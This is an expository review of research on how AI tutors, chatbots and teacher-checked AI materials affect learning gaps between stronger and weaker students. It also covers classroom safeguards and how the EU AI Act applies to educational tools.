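Judgement burden is the expertise and effort a learner needs to tell usable AI output from unusable. Dang and Nguyen (2026) introduced the term in *Verified, not generated* to explain why AI narrows gaps between people in some studies and widens them in others. The burden depends on how much the output varies in quality and on who has to check it.

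Dang and Nguyen predict that unchecked AI output favours students who already know enough to spot its errors, while checked output helps weaker students most. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells two pharmacy students that rifampicin raises the INR of a patient on warfarin. One remembers how rifampicin works and spots the mistake, but the other has no reason to doubt the explanation and learns it. If a teacher had corrected the explanation beforehand, the second student would have gained more, because the first already knew the right answer.

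Some of the evidence on which students gain and which fall behind comes from studies of people at work. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor. Stronger performers did better and weaker ones did worse. Both groups received similar advice, but their results differed because they acted on different parts of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a customer support assistant trained on the conversations of successful agents, and found that novices gained most.

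A more accurate model also reduces the burden of spotting errors, even if no teacher checks its output. Some harm has little to do with whether errors are spotted. Dang and Nguyen count the guarded tutor in Turkey as an example of judgement exercised in advance, but its main safeguard was to withhold answers, which stopped students from copying correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### Tutor-checked materials in an economics course

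Dang and Nguyen studied a compulsory first-year economics course at a UK university. The course is half microeconomics and half macroeconomics, and a single exam gives 50 marks to each. In 2024/25 the macroeconomics lecturer put the slides, readings and assessment guidance into Google's NotebookLM. For each week's topic, the lecturer used it to generate a ten-minute podcast, a list of common questions with answers, and a study guide with quiz questions and model answers.

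A teaching assistant whom the students knew checked everything against the course material and regenerated sections that were vague or didn't match it. Students then received the materials labelled "AI-generated and academically verified". Using them was optional, and students never had to prompt the model.

The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Dang and Nguyen could therefore use a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the half without the materials from the change in the half that got them. This removes the effect of anything that changed both halves equally, such as a weaker intake. The study covered 85 students in each year, for a total of 170 students and 340 marks.

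| Average mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomics (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |
| Microeconomics (no AI materials) | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +2.34 |

Dang and Nguyen estimated an average gain of 2.34 marks (p = 0.045) over what they expected without the materials. Macroeconomics marks hardly rose, and more than two-thirds of the estimated gain comes from a fall in microeconomics marks.

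The clearest change was among low marks. In British degrees, most graduate employers and postgraduate courses look for an upper second, which requires 60%, or 30 marks out of 50 here. The number of marks below 30 fell from 20 to 9 in macroeconomics but rose from 6 to 16 in microeconomics. The combined difference is equivalent to 21 students in a class of 85, so the share of macroeconomics marks below the boundary was 24.7 percentage points lower than expected from the change in microeconomics (p = 0.001). About three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks, and almost none came from the 30th percentile upwards. Nobody failed the course in either year, so the study cannot show whether such materials prevent failure.

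The average gain depends on a few very low marks in the earlier year. Without that year's eight lowest-scoring macroeconomics students, the gain falls to 1.41 marks, which could be due to chance. The share of marks below 30 still falls by about 20 percentage points.

One earlier cohort is too few to show whether marks in the two halves normally rise and fall together. The 2023/24 macroeconomics marks also look unusually spread out, with a standard deviation of 7.1, compared with 4.3 to 5.0 for the other three sets. If that class happened to include several students who were very weak at macroeconomics, a more typical class the next year would look like a gain for weak students. A change in the relative difficulty of the two halves is a less likely explanation, because the same examiner wrote both years' papers at the same time.

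Students may also have moved revision time from microeconomics to macroeconomics, since they revised for both after receiving the new materials. Across both halves, there were 26 marks below 30 in the first year and 25 in the second, and the average total fell from 70.0 to 69.1. Low marks moving from one half to the other could produce this pattern, but so could a real benefit in a weaker year. Dang and Nguyen argue that shifting time should weaken the correlation between students' marks in the two halves. It instead rose from 0.28 to 0.48, but that change could be due to chance, and they accept that it does not rule out a shift in revision time.

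The "bottom fifth" is the fifth of students with the lowest examination marks, and these were different people each year. The researchers had no measure of students' earlier performance, so they could not show that students who started out weak gained most.

No group received the same AI materials unchecked, so the study could not test the prediction about unchecked output. The pattern of gains fits the prediction about checked output, but the quizzes may have helped as retrieval practice, or the podcasts may have helped students who found lectures hard to follow, whether or not anyone had checked them. Dang and Nguyen suggest randomly giving students checked or unchecked versions of the same material.

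Producing and checking each week's set took about 30 minutes, or 2.5 hours in total, less than two minutes per student. The graduate teaching assistant's (GTA's) name also mattered to students, one of whom said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA." That trust would become a risk if the name stayed but the checking became careless. Teachers can also supervise students while they use a chatbot, as in the retrieval practice tutorials in India that Daniel, Nivethitha and colleagues (2026) describe in *Integrating ChatGPT into knowledge-retrieval tutorials in undergraduate medical education*.

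### Two tools for students writing proofs

Confidence may affect which tools students use. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, studied 148 students in a proof-writing mathematics course at an American university. A randomly chosen half received two AI tools after the first midterm, and the rest received them after the second.

One tool was a GPT-4o chatbot with no access to course content. It was instructed to guide students with questions, but it would give the answer if a student kept asking. The other tool reviewed proofs using GPT-4o or OpenAI's o1. It had the instructors' solutions and highlighted faulty lines in a student's proof, but students could not talk to it. During the period when only one group had the tools, that group averaged 99.6% on homework and the other group averaged 96.6%. Their exam scores did not differ significantly.

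Once everyone had both tools, students with low self-efficacy (little belief that they could succeed in the course) used the chatbot more, and heavier chatbot use was associated with lower scores on the third midterm. In the researchers' analysis, this use accounted for part of the link between low self-efficacy and low scores. Before the final examination, these students used the proof-review tool more, and greater use was associated with higher final scores.

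This pattern fits the idea of judgement burden, because the review tool worked from instructors' solutions. But students chose how much to use each tool, so the trial does not show that the chatbot lowered anyone's score. A student who is lost will ask more questions and also do worse in the examination. Adjusting for self-efficacy, homework and earlier examinations cut the association between chatbot use and midterm scores by nearly half. The associations also changed from one examination to the next. Review tool use was not significantly associated with third midterm scores, nor was chatbot use with final scores. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether heavy chatbot use causes low self-efficacy or results from it.

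### Students who start ahead and students who start behind

A trial needs four times as many students to detect a difference in gains between the stronger and weaker halves of its students as to detect an average gain of the same size. If it splits N students equally between AI and no AI, and scores have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average gain is 2s/√N. The standard error of the difference between the two halves' gains is twice that, 4s/√N. Most studies of who benefits from AI are too small to detect such a difference.

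*Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that followed 168 third-year medical students in Changsha, China, in spring 2025. Some volunteered to practise with AI virtual patients on a system called DoctorU. The researchers matched 40 of them with 40 similar students who had not practised with it, then compared the two groups' scores in an OSCE with actors. Those who had practised scored an average of 4.0 points higher out of 100. The table splits the matched students by their scores on an earlier history-taking test.

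| Score on the earlier test | OSCE score with AI practice | OSCE score without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 87.3 | 84.4 | 3.0 |
| Middle third | 87.0 | 84.1 | 2.9 |
| Highest third | 88.1 | 82.2 | 5.9 |

The strongest students appear to have gained about twice as much from practising with AI as the others. He et al. suggest that students need a certain amount of knowledge before they can benefit fully from practising alone with AI. However, the difference in gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.63). It also comes mainly from the students without AI practice, among whom those with the best earlier scores (only 13 students) did worst in the OSCE. The students who practised with AI scored almost the same whatever their starting level.

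A dental trial provides tentative evidence of the opposite pattern. Wen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance*, randomly assigned 123 students in China to a week of training with guidance from either ChatGPT-4.0 or an instructor. Research assistants checked ChatGPT's output for errors. Afterwards, students rated, on a 40-point scale, how well they managed their own learning. Among those with low scores on an earlier knowledge test, the ChatGPT group rated themselves 6.1 points higher than the instructor group. Among those with high scores, the difference was 1.2 points. This is consistent with checked output helping weaker students most, but it relies on self-ratings. The ChatGPT group also scored higher on a practical test (77.3 against 67.4 out of 100), but Wen and colleagues did not report those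 scores separately for weaker and stronger students.

How students use AI may partly explain why some benefit more than others. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 318 university students learned Python or game theory, and some, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4o. All of them then took an exam without it. Students who knew more beforehand were more likely to try problems before asking for help, or to check the answers. They also appeared to gain more from having AI, but these differences were not statistically significant.

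Comparing the two subjects gives a rough test of the theory of judgement burden. GPT-4o got nearly all the Python problems right but made more mistakes in game theory, so if the theory is right, prior knowledge should have been more useful in game theory, where it could help students spot those errors. But the estimated advantage for better-prepared students was larger in Python. The estimates are too uncertain to be strong evidence, but they suggest that trying a problem first may matter more than catching errors.

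Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, also found that grades and prior knowledge did not significantly predict who gained. In their study, 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, spent three days studying how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group scored 56% on the final test and the other group 48%. Students who were better at prompting and checking AI gained more, but because the subject was language models, skill at using them may have overlapped with knowledge of the topic. Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine dropped out of the group with it, which may have distorted the comparison.

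In the same experiment, some beginners with ChatGPT also received a map of the main concepts and the order in which to study them. They averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners without the map, and their scores were less spread out. The map seemed to help students who were poor at using AI the most, though the evidence was weak. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. Teachers may therefore help beginners more by giving them a list of topics than by telling them to spend longer with the chatbot.

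The results for adults outside education are mixed too. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports that after AI assistance, less educated adults did better on an open-ended follow-up question by 0.24 standard deviations. More educated adults improved by 0.12, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant either, so the results don't show that AI helped only the less educated group.

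University records cover far more people, but the grades in them can rise because AI wrote the coursework. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 138,386 students at the University of Michigan. It compares courses that rely heavily on take-home work with courses that rely on supervised assessment, before and after ChatGPT's release. The effect on grades did not detectably differ between students with stronger and weaker academic backgrounds. The paper also describes an Israeli study by Hausman and colleagues, in which grades in courses based on take-home work rose most near the 25th percentile. That narrows the gap in grades, but it does not show that weaker students learned more.

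### Cost, gender, language and connection

Most evidence on the cost of AI compares the tools rather than the students who use them. *Performance of large language models on sleep medicine certification examination* reports that paid versions of chatbots scored 5.1 to 8.6 percentage points higher than free ones. The largest gap, for ChatGPT, was about 17 more correct answers out of 197 questions. Subscriptions typically cost $20 to $30 a month per model. If the free version makes more mistakes, students who cannot pay have more to check. But the Texas students did well with the free version, and companies often change what they offer for free.

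Few medical students seem to pay for AI. In *Perceptions and Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Students*, a survey of 167 students, about 91% of AI users used the free version of ChatGPT, and 11.4% of all participants had a paid subscription. Only 4.3% of the students invited took part, so the figures may not be typical.

Men use AI more than women in some surveys. *Attitudes and Usage of ChatGPT Among Medical and Paramedical Students in Iran* reports that 75.9% of men and 60.5% of women had used ChatGPT. In the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, Sulaiman found that women's odds of knowing AI well were about a third of men's (0.34), and their odds of viewing it positively were about half (0.46). Neither survey measured learning. If women use chatbots less for practice, they may miss good explanations, but they may also copy fewer answers. Field of study may matter more than gender,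 since Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, found that adoption at an American college varied more by field than by demographic group.

In the survey of 167 medical students, about 95% of those who used AI used it mainly in English. A student who reads English slowly may get less from an hour with a chatbot, and biased marking of second-language writing could add to the disadvantage. AI can also help with language. One student in the King's study said she missed about a fifth of each lecture because people spoke quickly, but she could pause and replay the podcast.

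None of these studies compared students who had good internet connections with those who had poor ones. A student on a ward or a train without a signal can't use an online chatbot, but can use checked materials downloaded in advance. Another student in the King's study, who had a paid job, said that having everything on her phone, offline, "levelled the playing field for me".

### A tutor for everyone

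Many people expect AI to narrow gaps between students because it would most help those who could never afford a private tutor. Wealthier students can already get individual explanations and extra practice, and a chatbot could offer these to other students at little or no cost.

Some evidence suggests that AI can do a tutor's work. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help in mathematics from LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had help only from human tutors. Tutors worked with LearnLM and praised the questions it drafted, so the trial did not test leaving pupils alone with a chatbot. The comparison also does not show whether weaker pupils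 gained more than stronger ones.

The evidence from pharmacy is weaker. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* reports that pharmacy students who used an AI tutor scored higher than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students who used it in seven or more sessions scored higher on average than those who used it once or twice, but this may be because keen students used it more.

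Even a good AI tutor may not narrow the gap between students who have private tutors and those who do not, because both groups can use it. Suppose a private tutor raises a law student's exam score by eight points, and an AI tutor adds two more. If the AI tutor adds five points for a classmate who has no private tutor, the gap due to tutoring falls from eight points to five. But if the classmate mostly asks the AI for answers and gains only one point, while the tutored student learns to question its answers and still gains two, the gap grows to nine.

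## Ways of using AI that protect learning

Teachers cannot watch every student who practises with a chatbot, but they can set up the practice so that students still do most of the thinking. Each safeguard in the table addresses a different failure.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting the question before seeing AI output | AI replaces the effort of recall | Slower practice |
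| Hints in place of answers | Students copy a finished answer | Longer sessions |
| Restriction to course sources | The AI's answers conflict with the course or local practice | Keeping the documents up to date |
| Expert checking | Students learn from a wrong key or explanation | Teachers' time |
| A later test without AI | Practice scores overstate what students can do alone | New questions and time to take the test |
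| Oral explanation to a teacher | Students match the expected answer without understanding it | Teachers' time and some students' nerves |

### Attempting the question first

The easiest safeguard is for students to write down an answer, and their reason for it, before they open the chatbot. This makes them recall the material and lets them correct their own mistakes. A practice platform can enforce this by hiding the AI's comments until the student submits something, but some students will type filler to get past it.

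Research on retrieval practice supports having students attempt an answer, whether or not they then use AI. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026), a report on education in general, links constructive use of AI in experiments with better learning, and taking its output at face value with worse learning. This contrast is broader than whether students answer before using AI. A direct test would give all students the same chatbot and randomise only whether they attempt an answer before or after using it.

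Nguyen recommends a four-step routine: attempt, compare, critique and act. Suppose a second-year medical student gets a practice case about a 24-year-old woman with sudden, sharp chest pain that is worse when she breathes in. The patient takes a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen, and her pulse is 92.

**Attempt.** Before opening the chatbot, the student writes that the most likely cause is a blood clot in the lungs and the second most likely is pneumonia. She would order a D-dimer, a blood test that can help rule out a clot.

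**Compare.** She asks a chatbot approved by her school for other diagnoses and next steps, and sets its list beside her own.

**Critique.** She accepts, modifies or rejects each suggestion, or marks it as uncertain, and gives a reason based on a clinical guideline.

| AI suggestion | Decision | Student's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consider a collapsed lung | Accept | This can also cause sudden pain on breathing in, and I missed it. |
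| Order a CT scan of the lungs at once | Modify | The guideline uses a risk score first. She scores low enough to have the blood test, then a scan if it is positive. |
| Rule out a clot if her oxygen level is normal | Reject | Patients with a clot can have normal oxygen levels. |
| Consider inflammation around the heart | Uncertain | That pain often eases on leaning forward, but the case doesn't mention whether hers does. |

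**Act.** She chooses one change for the next case, estimating how likely a diagnosis is before ordering a test for it. Her teacher later discusses the uncertain suggestion with her and asks how the AI's list affected her thinking.

The critique step is hardest for the students who most need help. A beginner who doesn't open the guideline might accept all four suggestions, including the false claim about oxygen. Nguyen therefore wants schools to teach students how to check AI output, as part of clinical reasoning.

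Nguyen and two co-authors propose the routine for schools to test, and have no data on whether it works. They suggest starting with one or two low-stakes activities and deciding beforehand what to measure, such as improvement between attempts and the time teachers spend.

### Supervised practice in India and Sri Lanka

Daniel and colleagues tested a similar routine under close supervision at a medical college in southern India in 2025. Third-year students used GPT-4 in four weekly two-hour sessions on community medicine. Each session had five multiple-choice questions that required analysis or judgement. In one question, a man with tuberculosis still has bacteria in his sputum after two months of treatment, and students must choose the next step.

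Students first chose an answer and justified it. In groups of eight to ten, they entered their reasoning into ChatGPT and asked it to analyse every option. They then revised their answers and wrote a short reflection. Tutors stepped in when ChatGPT was wrong, incomplete or unclear, and encouraged students to check its claims against a textbook.

| Test taken by 253 students | Average score |
|---|---|
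| Before the sessions | 61.8 |
| Straight afterwards | 64.1 |
| One month later | 65.6 |
| Three months later | 65.4 |

The gain held for three months, longer than most trials of AI practice have followed students. But the study cannot show that the sessions caused it, because every student took part. Half the classes started a week later than the others, but all had finished before the first follow-up test, so the follow-up had no comparison group. Ordinary teaching could have raised scores over the same months. Scores rose further after the sessions ended, which suggests that something else was helping, since people usually forget some of what they learn.

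The size of the gain is also unclear. If the scores in the table are percentages, the immediate gain was about half a question on a 20-question test. But the study's abstract reports a gain of 2.4 questions, from 12.8 to 15.2 out of 20. Daniel and colleagues' effect size fits the smaller gain, but the scores in the table vary much less between students than percentages on a 20-question test normally would.

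Students who began in the lower half gained 2.9 points immediately, compared with 1.8 for the upper half. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), although Daniel and colleagues emphasise the benefit to weaker students. Low scores also tend to rise the next time partly by chance, as with the weakest memos in the Minnesota trial.

Daniel and colleagues put the cost at $4.50 per student. Supervision may cost a school more. If each group of ten needs its own tutor, 250 students would need 25 groups and 200 hours of tutoring over the four weeks. The researchers recommend a trial that compares retrieval practice with AI, retrieval practice alone and AI alone, which could show whether the AI adds anything. They also recommend measuring more than multiple-choice scores. Lai, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions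 Education*, found that no randomised trial in their review had measured professional behaviour or patients' health.

*Effectiveness and students' perception of tutor-guided AI navigation in undergraduate medical education* (Randombage, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) compared learning with ChatGPT with and without a tutor among 87 final-year medical students in Sri Lanka who were studying diabetes in pregnancy. In a 90-minute session, a tutor gave 59 of them structured prompts and helped them interpret and criticise the answers. The other 28 explored the same material with ChatGPT alone.

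The median score rose from 4 to 7 out of 10 in both groups. The average gain was 0.36 standard deviations larger with a tutor, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Randombage and colleagues did not randomise the students, and they used the same ten questions before and straight after the session. Supervision might still help students remember more or check AI output better when they next work alone, but the study measured neither.

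### Hints from a tool built for the course

An AI tutor that gives hints starts by asking the student for an answer and a reason. It finds the first wrong step in the student's reasoning and asks a smaller question about it. If the student is still stuck, the next hint reveals more. After a set number of attempts, the tutor should explain the answer, because a student who lacks a basic fact cannot reach the answer by reasoning.

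The guarded tutor in Turkey avoided most of the harm that an open chatbot caused, but it did not raise exam scores. Roark, Choi and colleagues tested the approach in medical education in *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* (2026). In spring 2026, 44 second-year students at the University of South Carolina prepared to discuss two cases, one on Cushing disease (caused by too much of the hormone cortisol) and one on prostate cancer. Each student used a custom version of ChatGPT for one case and ordinary resources for the other, assigned at random.

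Teachers helped write the tool's instructions, which were based on the learning objectives for each case. The tool prompted students to explain and justify their reasoning and directed them to suitable reading.

| Measure | With the custom tool | With ordinary resources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation form, out of 12 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Group discussion, out of 16 | 14.9 | 13.7 |
| Quiz 2 to 4 days later, out of 2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
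| Questions in the end-of-block exam, out of 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Students were clearly better prepared with the tool, and the teachers who scored them did not know who had used it. The gain in the later examination narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). There were only two questions per case, and 26 of the 44 students got the same score for both cases, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

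Extra study time could explain some of the better preparation. Of the 26 students who commented on the tool, 16 said that preparing with it took longer than usual. The tool also changed what students studied. With it, 75% named disease mechanisms as something they needed to learn, compared with 48% without it, but only 9% named treatment, compared with 29%. The focus on mechanisms suited a pathology course, but a tool that steers students towards one part of a subject may lead them to neglect another.

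Restricting a tool to course sources is a separate safeguard from giving hints, although Roark and colleagues combined the two. A common method is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches approved documents for passages that match the student's question, then gives them to the model with an instruction to answer from them. The student can open the passages to check the answer. If the search finds nothing relevant, the tool should report this instead of answering from what the model learned in training.

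Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025) reports that students overwhelmingly trusted NeuroBot, a tool of this kind for a neuroscience course, more than general chatbots. This trust doesn't show that they learned more, and it could do harm if the documents are out of date. If a hospital changes a recommended dose in March and the approved slides date from the previous September, the tool will present the old dose as correct, so someone at the school has to keep the documents current.

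Roark and colleagues could not tell whether their tool was better than a general chatbot, because they did not assign anyone to use one. They recommend comparing a course tool with both a general chatbot and ordinary preparation.

### Expert checking and the time it takes

Errors in AI explanations can do more harm than correct explanations do good. Solan (2026), in *Study*, describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the diagnostic accuracy of junior medical students. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Having experts check AI explanations could therefore prevent harm without making the explanations useful.

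Ong and Sui, in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, suggest that AI's effect on learning depends on how students use it. They contrast a study in which AI output checked by experts brought no benefit with one in which students worked through cases with AI under supervision. Students who are given a correct explanation may have little left to work out themselves.

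An expert can check a practice question by answering it before looking at the AI's key, then comparing answers. The expert should also look for a second correct option and read the explanation that students will see. Students' answers can later expose faults that the expert missed. In the Swiss obstetrics study, reviewers eventually approved only about a quarter of the AI drafts, so a teacher has to generate far more questions than students will get.

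Checking AI-written questions can use up the time that AI saves, so it is much more practical when many students share the material, as they did in the UK economics course. Suppose a chatbot writes 20 personalised questions for each of 100 students, and an expert needs three minutes to check each question. Checking all 2,000 would take 100 hours. A shared bank of 200 questions would take ten hours to check, and next year's students could use it too.

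*Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership* describes a training programme for medical specialists in which AI wrote questions on each trainee's weak topics and the programme director reviewed and edited them. The article calls for studies of whether this saves time. AI may save more time on marking. *Education Research*, a study of a neuroscience course for medical students, reports that teachers' workload fell substantially when a language model scored practice interviews and short answers. Teachers keep that time saving only if they check a sample of the scores rather than all of them.

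### A map that directs students to weak topics

Schools can also personalise practice by choosing questions for each student from a shared bank. *AI Curriculum Mapping Boosts Medical Exam Scores* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial of this approach published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers used a language model to link each practice question to the knowledge it required, and senior clinical teachers checked the links. Fixed rules then directed students to questions on their weaker areas while keeping important topics covered.

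The trial began with 500 medical undergraduates, of whom 370 completed 750 practice questions and a 150-question final test. Students who followed the map spent 49.6% of their practice on areas that needed work, compared with 24.8% for those who got questions in shuffled order. The students who followed the map answered 70.2% of the final test correctly, while the other group answered 65.1% correctly. After adjustment, the difference was 4.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.0).

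Students who finished had done the same number of questions whichever group they were in, so the gain did not come from extra questions. But 26% of the students dropped out. Yesil suggests that concentrating on weak topics may have tired them, but checking this would require separate dropout rates for each group. If struggling students were more likely to drop out of the group with the map, the result would overstate the map's benefit.

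A map is also limited by the material used to build it. If teachers build one only from past papers, students can use it to find their weakest topics among those usually examined, but not among those the examination leaves out. The map has to cover the whole curriculum to avoid the score inflation described earlier.

### Later tests and spoken explanations

A later test without AI shows whether students can still do what they did with help. Two weeks after a practice session, for example, a tool could give a student new cases on the topics where she did well and switch off the hints. If she scored 90% with AI and 60% without it, she should practise those topics again. The cases should be new because she may recognise the old ones. The test is also retrieval practice, so it can strengthen her memory.

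Students may use AI differently when they know a test is coming. Dickinson and Marshall (2026), in *An accountability moment is what makes AI work for learning*, describe two students in a UK focus group. A mathematics student did their own assignments because an examination would later cover similar material. A computing student, whose module had only coursework, had let AI structure an entire assignment on "autopilot". Comparing two students in different subjects cannot establish the effect of a later test, but their reasons are easy to understand.

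Dickinson and Marshall also surveyed 1,055 students at 52 UK institutions, and 38% said they sometimes submitted work that they could not fully explain without going back to their sources. A teacher can discover this in a short conversation by picking one answer, asking for the reasoning without notes, and then changing a fact. For example, after a law student explains why the price tag on a coat is not an offer, the teacher might ask about an advertisement that promises the coat for £50 to the first customer on Saturday. That may well be an offer, because the shop has made a definite promise to whoever arrives first. A student who has memorised "displays are not offers" is likely to miss the difference.

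Five minutes with each of 100 students takes more than eight hours. A teacher could instead see a random quarter of the class each week, which takes about two. Some students will find these conversations stressful, and 14% of those in the survey said they would feel anxious or worse if a tutor asked them to explain their last assessed work without notes. Keeping the conversations ungraded should help. Teachers also need to judge the reasoning separately from accent and fluency, or the safeguard will disadvantage second-language speakers.

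### Students who use another chatbot

A student who dislikes hints can open an unrestricted chatbot in another window. In Roark and colleagues' study, 38% of survey responses about ordinary preparation reported using general AI tools. A school can block these tools in a supervised session but not at home.

Students can copy answers from another chatbot, which weakens hints and course restrictions more than it weakens later tests. A student who does this still has to take the test alone, and a low score gives her a reason to practise differently. She may not change how she practises, but the score shows the problem while there is still time to correct it.

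Difficulty may also put students off, though the evidence on satisfaction is mixed. In the fence experiment by Asher and colleagues, people who had to correct their own mistakes spent nearly twice as long on the task but found it less frustrating. Students in India rated their satisfaction with the supervised sessions at 4.25 out of 5 on average. In South Carolina, the most common complaint was the time the tool took. But these people had joined an experiment or attended an organised session, so their ratings do not show which tool they would choose when tired and revising alone.

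Schools should therefore measure the scores of everyone they offer a tool to, including those who stop using it. Suppose a hint-based tutor raises scores by six points for the half of a class that keeps using it, while the other half switches to an open chatbot and loses three points. The average gain is 1.5 points, but a study of only the remaining users would find a gain four times as large.

### The European Union's AI Act

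In the European Union, a practice tool's legal status depends largely on its intended use. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in education and vocational training, including when schools use those outcomes to steer students' learning. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight.

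These requirements apply to educational systems from 2 December 2027, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Systems in use before that date fall under the requirements only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, which could affect some public universities.

It is less clear which formative tools count as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that reports students' grades, strengths and weaknesses after each unit. The reports support learning, but teachers also use them when deciding final grades, so the tool affects summative assessment. By contrast, the Commission describes a pronunciation tool that plays no part in grades and gives feedback that only students use.

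On this reasoning, a virtual patient that only helps a student to practise would probably fall outside the high-risk category. It could become high-risk if the school used its scores to decide who may progress. A tool like the curriculum map is harder to classify because it evaluates students to steer their learning, even if nobody grades them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how it interprets the categories, but they are not final and do not settle the question.

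In the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for ambiguous wording in a teacher's examination can qualify for an exception if it leaves the content and difficulty unchanged and the teacher makes the final decisions. That reasoning does not easily extend to a tool that writes the questions.

The amended Act also requires schools and other organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, which would include teachers who supervise practice with it. In exceptional cases, and where strictly necessary, they may process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. A university might need such data to find out whether an AI marker treats ethnic groups or disabled students differently.

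### Professional standards in medicine and law

Professional bodies have standards that are relevant to practising with AI but do not prescribe these safeguards. According to Roark and colleagues, Standard 6.3 of the Liaison Committee on Medical Education, which accredits medical schools in the United States, emphasises preparing students for lifelong self-directed learning. Students using the custom tool scored higher on a form that documented this kind of learning, but the researchers do not treat this as proof that the standard had been met.

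Daniel and colleagues report that the General Medical Council, which sets the outcomes that UK medical graduates must achieve, emphasises digital professionalism and the critical appraisal of AI output. The critique step in Nguyen's routine would let students practise this appraisal, whereas a tool that only supplies correct answers would not.

California requires State Bar staff to get approval before using AI to draft bar exam questions, but the requirement does not cover questions that a candidate asks a chatbot to write for private revision.
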